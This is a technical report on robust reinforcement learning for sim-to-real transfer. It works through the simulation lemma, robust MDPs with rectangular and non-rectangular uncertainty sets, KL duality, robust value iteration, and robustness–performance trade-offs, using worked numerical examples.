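# Robust reinforcement learning when the deployment environment differs from the training environment, and sim-to-real transfer with little data

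## Why a policy trained in one environment fails in another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The program's policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action based on the current state or the history so far. Learning a policy takes many trials, and on a physical robot each one takes time and money and sometimes breaks a part. Engineers therefore usually train the policy in a simulator, where trials take almost no time or money, and then move it to the real environment. The policy often does worse there because the real environment responds differently to the same actions. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning look for policies that work well despite such differences. Sim-to-real transfer is the broader task of getting a simulator-trained policy to work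 on real equipment, preferably with little real-world data.

### A robot task as a Markov decision process

*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang et al., 2024) includes a simple task that illustrates the basic terms. A robot arm has to push a 75 mm-wide puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. The state consists of four numbers, two coordinates for the tip of the arm and two for the puck. Eight times a second, the policy reads the state and chooses an action, which is a small horizontal displacement of the tip. The reward includes a bonus for getting the puck to the edge and penalties when the tip is too far from the puck or the puck is too far from its goal.

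Physics determines where the puck goes between one reading and the next. The transition kernel, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. States, actions, rewards and a transition kernel make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the puck reached its current state.

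The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode. At eight decisions a second, an episode lasting 12.5 seconds has a horizon of 100. A policy's value is its average total reward per episode. For tasks with no natural end, theorists use a discount factor γ, a number below 1, and give a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ. The quantity 1/(1−γ) then takes the place of H, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls it the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps. Theorists also usually scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no policy's value can exceed H, or 1/(1−γ) in the discounted case.

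Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a policy that solved the puck task in their simulator but failed on the real arm, even though they had randomized the table's friction during training. When they continued training the policy on the real arm, it still failed in all six runs. When they instead used the simulator to train a set of exploratory policies, and used those to collect the real data, the arm learned the task in all six runs. Six runs per method is a small experiment, but if the two methods were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur only about twice in a thousand such experiments.

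### Where the mismatch enters

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, sort the differences between simulator and reality into four groups.

- **Dynamics.** Simulators usually treat bodies as perfectly rigid and replace contact with simplified formulas. Friction coefficients and masses may be wrong. Batteries, whose voltage sags under load and so cuts the available torque, rarely appear in the model at all.
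- **Perception.** Real lighting and surface textures look different from rendered ones. Real sensor noise also depends on the scene and persists from one frame to the next, where many simulators add simple Gaussian noise.
- **Actuation.** Most simulated motors deliver the commanded torque instantly. Real ones lag, have dead zones, and sit behind vendor firmware that filters and caps commands.
- **System design.** Real robots lose data packets, hit safety stops, and may run their control loops at a different frequency from the simulated one.

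Delays fall into more than one of these groups. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the total latency of a simple sequential controller as the sum of five delays, for perception, state estimation, running the policy, communication and actuation. One step of the puck-pushing arm lasts 125 milliseconds, so if the total latency were that long, every action would be based on a state one full step out of date.

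The rest of this report deals mainly with dynamics. In the standard formulation, the simulator and the real environment share their states, actions and rewards, and only the transition kernel differs. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) calls this setting off-dynamics reinforcement learning when the simulator is easy to query and access to the real environment is limited. A slow motor or a late command also counts as an error in the transition kernel, because it changes what follows from an action, provided that the state includes the last few commands. Camera errors are harder to treat this way because they prevent the policy from seeing the true state. Within physical interaction, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) rates dynamic gaps as harder to eliminate than kinematic ones (errors in the geometry of motion), because physics engines capture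 friction, contact and deformation only in part.

Training can make simulator errors more harmful. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may score well in simulation simply by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. Training reinforces actions that earn high simulated reward, including those whose reward the simulator overstates. A simulator can therefore be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in the few states the policy has learned to exploit.

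Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and "performance gap" for the difference between a policy's returns in the two. They present the performance gap as the quantity to minimize, but minimizing it alone does not ensure a good policy. A policy that never touches the puck it is supposed to move earns about the same return in both environments, so its performance gap is almost zero. Below, "sim-to-real gap" means the best achievable real-world return minus the deployed policy's real-world return, and by this measure the idle policy has a large gap.

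### How small errors add up: the simulation lemma

The classical simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns, Daphne Koller and Satinder Singh around 2000, bounds how much return a policy can lose because its simulator is slightly wrong. It measures the simulator's error in total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, if the puck either slides or sticks after a certain push, and it slides with probability 0.90 in simulation but 0.85 in reality, the TV between the two distributions is 0.05.

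Let ε_sim be a number that this distance never exceeds, at any state, action or step. In the version that Wagenmaker and colleagues prove, with rewards between 0 and 1, the simulator's best policy loses at most

2H²ε_sim

in the real environment, compared with the best policy there.

At each step, the simulator assigns at most ε_sim of the probability to the wrong next states. A wrong state can change the robot's reward over the rest of the episode by at most H, so each step adds at most H × ε_sim to the error. An episode has H steps, so the simulator's estimate of any fixed policy's value is off by at most H²ε_sim.

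The factor of 2 appears because choosing a policy involves two estimates, each of which can be wrong by up to H²ε_sim. The simulator may underestimate the value of the truly best policy and overestimate the value of the policy that scores highest in simulation. Since the latter scores at least as well as the truly best policy in the simulator, its real value can be at most 2H²ε_sim lower.

When H = 100 and ε_sim = 0.001, each step contributes up to 0.1 and the whole episode up to 10, and the bound on the loss is 20 out of a possible 100. When ε_sim = 0.005, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than that. The single push in the example above has an error of 0.05, ten times larger still.

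In the discounted form, the loss also grows with the square of the effective horizon (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). For γ = 0.99 and ε_sim = 0.001, the usual formula gives a loss of 19.8.

Part of this pessimism comes from careless counting. A mistake at step 90 can cost only the ten or so rewards that remain, so charging H for every mistake roughly doubles the bill. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found a subtler source of waste. The usual proof lets fresh probability go astray at every step, until more than all of it has done so. They instead track the probability that the simulated and real episodes still coincide, which is at least (1 − ε_sim)ᵗ after t steps. For known rewards the error in a fixed policy's value is then at most

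H − [1 − (1 − ε_sim)^H] / ε_sim,

and twice this amount bounds the loss from choosing the wrong policy. For H = 100 the two bounds on the loss compare as follows.

| ε_sim | 2H²ε_sim | Twice the bound of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 9.6 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 42.3 |
| 0.02 | 400 | 113 |

The sharper bound is a limited improvement, since it also passes 100, at an ε_sim of about 0.016. No one can tighten the bound on the error for a fixed policy without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give a pair of environments that attain it. The agent stays in a rewarding state forever in one environment, while in the other it slips at each step, with probability ε_sim, into a state with no reward and no exit. For example, a robot's puck might fall off the table once in a thousand steps on average, when the simulator has no table edge. Over 100 steps, this lowers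 the expected reward from 100 to 95.2.

The lemma can't certify how a policy will perform on a real machine, for two reasons. The first is that ε_sim is usually unknown, and Wagenmaker and colleagues assume only that some such number exists. The second is that TV ignores distance. If a puck on a deterministic table stops one millimetre from where a deterministic simulator predicts, the TV between the two is 1, its maximum, even though the difference may be harmless. The lemma is still useful for explaining how errors compound over time and why long tasks need far better simulators than short ones. It gives only an upper bound on the loss, but Wagenmaker and colleagues also construct cases where direct transfer plus random exploration needs exponentially many real episodes to get the loss much below ε_sim.

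### Which data reduce which ignorance

A learner can get its data in three ways, which Chen and colleagues treat as separate problems.

With a **generative model**, the learner chooses any state and action and receives a sampled next state. It can put the puck in a corner, push left, and repeat this a thousand times. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the samples as independent draws from the true transition kernel, which makes this the simplest setting for theory. A simulator that can reset to any configuration comes close to a generative model. One that only runs whole episodes from a fixed start gives the learner less control over which states it samples.

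In the offline setting, the learner has a **fixed dataset** of logs from an earlier policy and cannot try new actions. If the logs contain no pushes near the corner, the learner has to train without them.

With **live interaction**, the online setting, the learner acts and sees what happens. It can visit the corner, but only through its own actions, and exploring takes time away from earning reward.

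A sim-to-real project typically combines something close to a generative model for the simulator with a small log or a few live episodes from the real environment. The two sources reduce different errors. Suppose the simulated puck slides after a given push with probability 0.50 and the real one with probability 0.55. The learner's estimate has a standard error of 0.005 after 10,000 simulated pushes and 0.0005 after a million. More simulated pushes make the estimate of 0.50 more precise, but they can't reduce the 0.05 mismatch with the real environment. The learner can detect this mismatch only from target data, meaning transitions recorded in the deployment environment.

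Target data can also miss changes in how the environment responds to actions the policy hasn't tried. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, give the example of a shop that orders its stock on a simulator's advice. If the shop keeps its old orders and sells out, it learns that everything sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. They prove that when the response to an untried action drifts, neither following the old policy nor recalibrating the simulator from that policy's data will detect the change. To detect it, the shop has to try a larger order and risk unsold goods.

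The model fitted to the data must also be able to represent the difference between simulation and reality. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) favours measuring physical parameters first, but acknowledges that the "real" system in its experiments was a second simulator that obeyed the same equations as the model being calibrated, so the right parameters removed the mismatch entirely. On real hardware, the dominant error comes from friction, backlash, latency and contact that the equations leave out, and adjusting masses and lengths cannot correct for these omissions.

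Researchers have developed four main responses to the mismatch:

- **Worst-case optimization** replaces the single simulator with an uncertainty set, a collection of transition kernels around a nominal environment (usually the simulator), and seeks the policy with the best return under the least favourable member; the formal model is the robust MDP.
- **Adversarial training** pits the policy against a second learner that disturbs it, as in the Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning method that *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes.
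- **Domain randomization** redraws physical parameters such as mass and friction for every training episode, so that the policy has to cope with many simulators at once.
- **Adaptation with target data** uses real transitions to correct the simulator, the policy or the estimates of its value.

Adaptation needs at least some real transitions. The other approaches can work without them, but the user has to decide in advance how, and by how much, the real environment may differ from the simulator.

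## Writing down and solving the worst-case problem

The simulation lemma bounds the loss of a policy trained without accounting for the mismatch, whereas worst-case optimization includes the mismatch in the training objective. Satia and Lave studied problems of this kind in 1973. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui found a large class of these problems that a computer can solve efficiently.

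A robust MDP has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but an uncertainty set U in place of the single transition kernel. If R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under kernel P, the problem is

max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ].

The inner minimum is the robust value of π. Theorists often picture the problem as a game in which the designer picks a policy, and then an imaginary opponent, called "nature" or "the adversary", picks the kernel that gives this policy its lowest value. The adversary is only shorthand for the minimization, but it makes the arguments much easier to follow.

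If the real kernel lies in U, the resulting policy's real return is at least its robust value, a guarantee that the simulation lemma could not give. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extends this to sets estimated from data. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the real kernel, the guarantee has at least a 95% chance of holding. The guarantee does not apply if the real kernel lies outside U. Even if the kernel lies inside U, some other policy may do far better in the real environment.

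### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

An ordinary MDP is easy to solve because the choice of action in one state doesn't restrict the choice in any other. An algorithm can therefore use the Bellman equation to compute each state's value from the values of the states that may follow it. The same approach works for a robust MDP if the adversary's choice in one state also doesn't restrict its choice in any other.

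In an (s,a)-rectangular set, each state-action pair has its own set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions, and the adversary may combine them freely. The name comes from geometry. A rectangle contains every combination of an allowed width and an allowed height, while a disc does not. For such sets the robust Bellman equation holds:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′), where V(s′) = max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

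Here Q(s, a) is the worst-case return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum over p.

The equation holds because, for a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its actions are the distributions it can choose for the next state, and its rewards are the policy's rewards with the sign reversed. By standard MDP theory, one transition kernel is then worst for the policy from every starting state, so the minimum can go inside the recursion.

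Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013 that a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, is enough. The adversary still chooses separately in each state, but a single choice sets the distributions for all the actions there. A policy may then gain from choosing actions at random. Grand-Clément shows that if k independent parameters describe the uncertainty in a state, the policy never needs to randomize among more than k + 1 actions there.

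An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how much these definitions matter. A machine has two buttons. One leads to a good state with reward 1, and the other leads to a bad state with reward 0. The machine then returns to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, an operator who knows which button leads to the good state gets a total discounted reward of 4.74. An operator who doesn't know can guarantee the following.

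| What the adversary may choose | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| One of the two wirings, fixed for good | 4.29 |
| Any random mixture of the two wirings | 2.37 |
| The destination of each button separately | 0 |

In the top row, the operator presses a button at random, sees where it leads, and presses the right one from then on. In the middle row, the adversary can make each button lead to the good state half the time, so there is nothing to learn. Pressing at random guarantees half of the full return, while always pressing the same button guarantees none. In the bottom row, the set is (s,a)-rectangular, and the adversary makes both buttons lead to the bad state.

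Only in the top row can learning during deployment improve the worst-case guarantee. The set in that row is s-rectangular but not convex, so it leaves out mixtures of its members. For a closed set that is either (s,a)-rectangular or both s-rectangular and convex, some policy that uses only the current state is optimal, so memory does not improve the guarantee. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that, under such sets, an adversary who can change the kernel at every step does no more damage than one who must fix it in advance. A rectangular set therefore also covers environments that change from step to step. A robot's real dynamics are usually steadier than that, and a policy that adapts to them can do better than the worst-case guarantee.

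### What goes wrong without rectangularity

Many simulator errors are correlated across states. For example, the same friction coefficient applies to every push on the table, so a simulator that sets it too low underestimates friction in every push.

Suppose the puck starts half its episodes in a spot where a slippery table helps the policy, and half in a spot where it hurts. The policy succeeds with probability p from the first spot and 1 − p from the second, where p depends on the friction and lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the friction is the same across the table, the policy succeeds half the time, whatever its value. In the rectangular version, the adversary can make the table sticky at the first spot and slippery at the second, so the guaranteed success rate drops to 0.2.

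The problem is generally intractable if the link between the states is kept. Even computing the robust value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method keeps the running time manageable as the problem grows.

Grand-Clément gives a proof in which the traveller has no choice of action. The states are towns joined by one-way roads, and the traveller earns 1 at every visit to the home town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads leading into each town must add up to 1, which links its choices at different towns. The adversary wants to delay each return home, but with n towns this condition caps the average time between returns at n steps. Because of discounting, the adversary does best when every return takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if a round trip can visit every town exactly once. Computing the robust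 value would therefore determine whether such a trip exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

The set in this proof is convex, so the problem is NP-hard even for convex sets. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating the robust value is also NP-hard without assumptions on the set.

According to Grand-Clément, the standard update can still be written down for a non-rectangular set, and it converges, but to the solution for a larger, rectangular set that contains the original. In the friction example, the algorithm would return 0.2 instead of the correct 0.5, with no sign of the error. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) says less precisely that non-rectangular sets have no contractive Bellman operator, meaning no update that brings any two value estimates closer together.

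### The charge of excessive caution, and some replies

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls rectangular sets quite conservative because they rule out any relation between the transition probabilities of different states. It instead proposes a factor model, later named r-rectangular, in which every next-state distribution is a weighted average of r underlying distributions. The weights are known, and the adversary can alter only the r distributions. With two surface materials, for example, the outcome of one push might depend 70% on the first and 30% on the second. If the adversary makes a material more slippery, the outcome of every push that involves it changes.

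The factor model remains solvable because its weights are never negative, so the version of each factor with the lowest average future value is the worst one for every state and action at once. This no longer holds if the reward depends on the next state, since an outcome can then be bad after one action and good after another.

Grand-Clément and colleagues show that when the Bellman equation works for a factor model, the robust value is the same as for the smallest rectangular set that contains the model, so the factor model is exactly as cautious as that set. They also prove that the Bellman equation can work for every possible reward function only if the uncertainty set's convex hull is rectangular. The factor model is still useful for constructing a rectangular set. Data from many different pushes help estimate the same few factors, so the resulting set may be much tighter than one built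 separately for each push.

Another response is to cap the number of times the kernel can deviate from the nominal one, as "lightning does not strike twice" sets do. k-rectangular sets generalize this idea. The best policy then depends on what has already happened, which a solver can handle by adding that record to the state.

The criticism that rectangular uncertainty sets are too cautious is fair when the main error is in one global quantity, such as mass or friction. Domain randomization suits that case better because it keeps the parameter at a single value throughout each simulated episode. The criticism is weaker when errors vary from place to place, as with unmodelled contacts or a worn patch on the table. Rectangularity has lasted mainly because it makes the problem solvable, which is not evidence that simulator errors vary independently from state to state.

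### Five kinds of uncertainty set

Designers usually centre U(s, a) on the nominal distribution p₀ and include every distribution p that is close enough to it. They can measure closeness in several ways.

| Set | Condition on p | What the adversary can do | Can it create new outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | ½ Σ \|p − p₀\| ≤ σ | Move up to σ of the probability anywhere | Yes, unless the definition forbids it |
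| Chi-squared | Σ (p − p₀)² / p₀ ≤ σ | Make possible outcomes more or less likely | No |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Σ p log(p / p₀) ≤ σ | Make possible outcomes more or less likely | No |
| Wasserstein | Least total of (probability moved × distance) ≤ σ | Move probability far in small amounts, or a short way in large ones | Yes |
| Contamination | p = (1 − σ)p₀ + σq, for any q | Replace p₀ with any distribution a fraction σ of the time | Yes |

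A "new outcome" is a next state to which the nominal environment gives probability zero. The chi-squared and KL formulas both divide by p₀, so giving such a state any probability makes the divergence infinite. If the simulated table has no edge, no chi-squared or KL set of any radius contains a kernel in which the puck falls off.

For TV sets, the answer depends on how the distance is defined. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, point out that earlier work on learning with TV sets defined the distance through a general family of divergences, which implicitly excluded new outcomes. They define the distance directly, as in the table, which allows new outcomes.

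Wasserstein sets account for the distance between states, which TV ignores, so a one-millimetre error in where the puck stops counts as only one millimetre. But the designer has to supply a sensible measure of that distance, which is easy for positions on a table and much harder when a state combines positions, speeds and contact forces.

The same value of σ means something different in each row, so a radius chosen for one kind of set can't be reused for another. The kind of set also affects how many simulator samples training needs, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*.

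### One choice between two actions

Suppose action A leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. Action B always leads to a state worth 7.5. In the nominal environment, A is worth 9, so it is the better choice.

With a TV ball of radius σ, limited to outcomes that are already possible, the adversary moves σ of A's probability from the good state to the zero state, which lowers A's value to 9 − 10σ. Action B has only one possible outcome, so its value stays at 7.5. The robust choice switches to B at σ = 0.15.

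If new outcomes are allowed, the adversary can make B lead to the zero state too, and B's value falls to 7.5(1 − σ). Action A now has the higher value until σ = 0.6. At σ = 0.3, for example, the best action differs between the two definitions, even though the simulator, metric and radius are the same.

The other uncertainty sets give further results. For the Wasserstein row, we assume that the zero state is 1 unit from A's good state and 4 units from B's.

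| Set | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | B becomes the better choice at |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV, existing outcomes only | 9 − 10σ | 7.5 | σ = 0.15 |
| TV, any outcome | 9 − 10σ | 7.5 − 7.5σ | σ = 0.6 |
| Chi-squared | 9 − 3√σ | 7.5 | σ = 0.25 |
| KL | no simple formula | 7.5 | σ = 0.092 |
| Wasserstein | 9 − 10σ | 7.5 − 1.875σ | σ = 0.18 |
| Contamination, any outcome | 9 − 9σ | 7.5 − 7.5σ | never |

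The thresholds 0.15, 0.25 and 0.092 all correspond to A's chance of success dropping from 0.9 to 0.75, and they differ only because they are in different units. The more important difference between the sets is in how they treat B. Under a set that excludes new outcomes, B counts as perfectly safe at any radius, because B never failed in the simulator. This is reasonable if the simulator's designers had good grounds for ruling out failure, but dangerous if they just never modelled it.

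The contamination result is no accident of the numbers. The adversary always uses its share σ to jump to the worst state anywhere, so the worst-case average of the next value is

(1 − σ) × (nominal average) + σ × (lowest value of any state).

The last term is the same for every action in every state, so it can't affect which action is best. Dropping it leaves the ordinary problem with discount factor γ(1 − σ) in place of γ. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, the effective horizon drops from 100 to about 50. When σ is the same everywhere, training for robustness to this kind of contamination therefore gives the same policy as training in the plain simulator with a lower discount factor.

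### How the KL dual reduces the search to one number

The robust Bellman equation contains a minimization for every state and action. With a million possible next states, each of these is a search over a million probabilities. Duality replaces it with a search over a single number. For a KL set, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, state the formula as

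min over p of E_p[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_p₀[exp(−V/λ)] − λσ },

where E_p is the average under p, and p ranges over the distributions whose KL divergence from p₀ is at most σ.

The first of the derivation's three steps replaces the hard limit on the divergence with a penalty. The adversary may now choose any p, but it minimizes E_p[V] + λ(KL − σ), so each unit of divergence above σ adds λ to the objective and each unit below subtracts λ.

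The next step is to solve this easier problem for a fixed λ. In the minimizing distribution, p(s) is proportional to p₀(s) × exp(−V(s)/λ). The adversary shifts the nominal probabilities towards low-value states, and the shift is stronger when λ is small. Substituting this distribution back into the problem gives the expression in braces.

The last step is to choose the penalty weight λ. Every λ gives a lower bound on the true worst case, because the adversary can always stay within the limit and incur no penalty. The highest of these bounds equals the worst case exactly, since the original problem is convex.

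As an example, let σ = 0.0923, the radius at which actions A and B tie. For action A, E_p₀[exp(−V/λ)] is 0.9 × exp(−10/λ) + 0.1. The bound is 7.07 at λ = 5 and 6.90 at λ = 20. It peaks at 7.50 when λ = 9.10, and the tilted distribution then puts probability 0.75 on the good state. A computer finds the peak quickly because the function of λ has no other local peaks.

The right-hand side also contains only averages under p₀, the distribution the simulator samples from, so the algorithm can compute the effect of the worst-case environment without simulating it.

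A very large radius also simplifies the problem. Wang and colleagues show that once σ reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel, the adversary can make the worst possible outcome certain. For action A this happens at log 10, or about 2.3, where its worst-case value reaches 0, while action B is still worth 7.5.

Chen and colleagues give similar formulas for TV and chi-squared sets, each with a single number, α, to optimize. Both formulas cap the values of the next states at α, take the nominal average, and subtract a penalty. For chi-squared the penalty is √(σ × variance). Action A's payoff has a variance of 9, which gives the 9 − 3√σ in the table. For TV the penalty is σ times the gap between α and the lowest value. The TV set allows new outcomes if that lowest value is taken over all states, but not if it is taken only over states with positive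 nominal probability. This choice can be a single line of code, and it determines whether the switch happens at 0.15 or 0.6.

### Robust value iteration, step by step

With the inner problem under control, the rest of the algorithm is ordinary value iteration. Chen and colleagues describe a version for (s,a)-rectangular sets that begins with samples from a generative model:

1. For every state and action, draw N next states from the simulator. Use their frequencies as the estimate of p₀.
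2. Set V(s) = 0 for every state.
3. For every state and action, use the dual formula to find the lowest average of V that any distribution in U(s, a) can produce.
4. Multiply this by γ and add the reward r(s, a) to get Q(s, a).
5. Set V(s) to the largest Q(s, a) in each state.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until V hardly changes. The policy takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) in each state.

Each sweep shrinks the error in V by at least a factor of γ. Grand-Clément gives a stopping rule: if no entry of V changes by more than ε(1 − γ) in a sweep, V is within ε of the true robust value. The policy computed from V then loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100. For the policy to be within 1 of the best robust value, the changes must fall to about 0.00005, which takes at most 990 sweeps. These figures cover the error from stopping early, not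 the error from estimating p₀ with a finite number of samples.

For s-rectangular sets, steps 3 to 5 merge into a small game in each state, where the agent chooses action probabilities and the adversary chooses distributions. Solving this game takes longer than doing the steps separately. When there are too many states to list, practitioners have to replace the table of values with a neural network.

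The minimizing distributions from the last sweep form an approximate worst-case kernel, and the robust policy is close to an ordinary optimal policy for the environment that kernel describes. An engineer can inspect the kernel to check whether a real machine could behave that way. If the worst case has the puck jumping across the table, the uncertainty set is too large or the wrong shape.

Pessimism builds up quickly, as a last example shows. A puck earns 1 for every step it stays on the table. In the simulator it never falls off, so with γ = 0.99 its value is 100. Adding an "off the table" state worth 0 and a TV set with σ = 0.01 that allows new outcomes lowers that value to 50.3. The first sweep gives the on-table state a value of 1, the second gives 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 = 1.98, and the third gives 2.94, with later sweeps leveling off at 50.3. With a KL set, or a TV set limited to outcomes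 that already occur in the simulator, the value would stay at 100 for any radius.

A shift of one percentage point has halved the value because the adversary can apply it again at every step. Over 100 steps, the chance that the puck is still on the table is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Anyone choosing a radius therefore has to consider its effect over the whole episode, since a radius that looks negligible for one step may allow an environment far worse than any the robot will meet.

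## Choosing how much robustness to ask for, and what it costs

The methods in the last section take the radius σ as given, so someone has to choose it. In the two-action example, the robust choice switches from A to B at a TV radius of 0.15 if the set excludes new outcomes. If the simulator was right, switching loses 1.5, because A was worth 9 and B only 7.5. Switching can gain more than that when the simulator was wrong. At σ = 0.5, for example, the guarantee for A is only 4, 3.5 less than for B.

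### Nominal return against worst-case return

In 2006 Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed to treat the two returns as separate goals and to maximize

w × (nominal return) + (1 − w) × (worst-case return),

where the weight w runs from 0 to 1. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy improves one return without lowering the other. Sweeping w traces out these policies, and the user can look at the whole curve before picking a point on it.

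When only the rewards are uncertain, an algorithm can find the entire curve in one pass, because the problem is a linear program in which w affects the objective but not the constraints. As w changes, the best solution stays at one corner of the feasible region over a range of values and then jumps to a neighbouring corner, so the algorithm only has to follow the jumps.

Xu and Mannor tried this on a problem in which an operator can either replace a machine at a known price or keep running it at an uncertain cost. The policy with the lowest nominal cost, 16.8, had a worst-case cost of 29.3. The most cautious policy had a nominal cost of 18.8 and a worst-case cost of 25.7. Full caution thus raises the nominal cost and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12% each, and intermediate trade-offs are also available.

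This method fails when transitions are uncertain, which is the main concern in sim-to-real work. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, an episode goes left or right with equal probability. The right branch always leads to a junction. The left branch nominally gives a reward of 10, but in the worst case it leads to the same junction. At the junction, the policy chooses between a certain reward of 5 and a reward that is nominally 8 but 4 in the worst case.

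With equal weights on the two returns, the best policy is to gamble if the agent arrived from the right and play safe if it arrived from the left. The agent can arrive from the left only if the nominal model is wrong, so only the worst case matters there. This policy has a nominal return of 9 and a worst-case return of 4.5, which sum to 13.5. A policy that ignores how the agent reached the junction can achieve at most 13. The best policy therefore needs memory, and larger problems can have too many histories for the calculation to be tractable.

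Applying the weights at every step, instead of to whole episodes, avoids the difficulty. The robust Bellman equation then averages the nominal and worst-case values of the next state. For a TV set, this is equivalent to shrinking the radius from σ to (1 − w)σ, as long as the adversary still has probability left to move. Varying σ can therefore replace varying w in practice, although it can miss policies that need memory.

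### Tracing the curve by varying σ

One can trace a curve by solving the robust problem for a series of radii, starting at zero, and then evaluating each policy twice, once in the nominal environment and once at a single test radius shared by all the policies. Comparing each policy at its own training radius would be misleading, because the policies would face adversaries of different strengths.

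Suppose there is also an action C, whose reward is 9 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. Its nominal value is 8.6 and its worst-case value is 8.6 − 4σ. With a test radius of 0.2, the sweep gives these results.

| Training radius | Action chosen | Nominal value | Worst-case value at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.067 | A | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.067 to 0.275 | C | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Above 0.275 | B | 7.5 | 7.5 |

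Moving from A to C lowers the nominal value by 0.4 and raises the worst-case value by 0.8. Moving from C to B lowers both, so training at σ = 0.3 for an environment that stays within 0.2 is a mistake.

For KL sets, the penalty weight λ in the dual formula is the rate at which the worst-case value falls as the radius σ grows. For action A at σ = 0.0923, λ is 9.1, so raising the radius by 0.01 lowers the worst-case value by about 0.09. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) extends this to whole episodes, where the rate is the average λ along the worst-case path multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), a factor of 99 when γ = 0.99.

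### What sets the price in linear-quadratic control

For one class of problems, there are formulas that relate the price of robustness to the physics of the machine. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is

x′ = Fx + Gu + w + δ,

where x is the state, u the command, w random noise (no longer a weight) and δ a disturbance that the adversary chooses. The matrices F and G describe the dynamics. The controller tries to minimize the long-run average of a quadratic penalty on states and commands.

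With δ = 0, this is the classical linear-quadratic regulator, which can be fragile when the model is slightly wrong. Setting w = 0 instead gives H∞ control, which guards against the worst disturbance and tends to be too cautious. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) keep both terms in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* and cap the average squared size of δ. This cap has the same role as σ. The disturbance δ can represent some errors in the dynamics as well as outside forces, because the worst δ is a linear function of the state, the command and the noise, which amounts to changing F and G.

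To find the best controller, the algorithm charges the adversary g² per unit of squared disturbance, and adjusts g until the adversary uses exactly its allowance. (The paper calls this number γ, but it has nothing to do with discounting.) A large g means little robustness. Lee and colleagues then bound the extra cost of the robust controller when the adversary is absent. If g is large enough, and leaving out constants and other properties of the system, this cost lies between

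(noise variance) × η² / g⁴ and (noise variance) / (ν g⁴).

The number ν measures controllability, and it is small if the commands can barely move the state in some direction. The number η measures how strongly disturbances build up while the ordinary controller is running, so it is large when the controlled system is close to instability. Robustness therefore requires little sacrifice for a machine whose commands strongly affect all its motions, but can require much more for one that is easily disturbed.

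Because of the fourth power, a little robustness adds very little nominal cost. The controller changes in proportion to 1/g², and the nominal cost grows with the square of that change because the ordinary controller already minimizes a smooth function. Doubling g therefore cuts both bounds by a factor of about 16. The loss is not gradual when choosing between discrete actions, since switching from A to B loses the full 1.5 at once.

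Lee and colleagues checked the pattern on a simple system with a position and a velocity, where the command acts only on the velocity. They designed controllers for allowances from 0 to 0.1 and tested every controller at 0.1. As they weakened the link from velocity to position, the trade-off curves became wider and the costs rose.

They also simulated a linearized Boeing 747. Under purely random noise, the ordinary controller did best, with the robust one close behind. When the average of the noise drifted slowly, the robust controller beat the ordinary one, the H∞ one and a standard hybrid of the two. Slow drift is a fair model of many real errors, such as a steady wind or a miscalibrated sensor, which are neither random noise nor a worst case.

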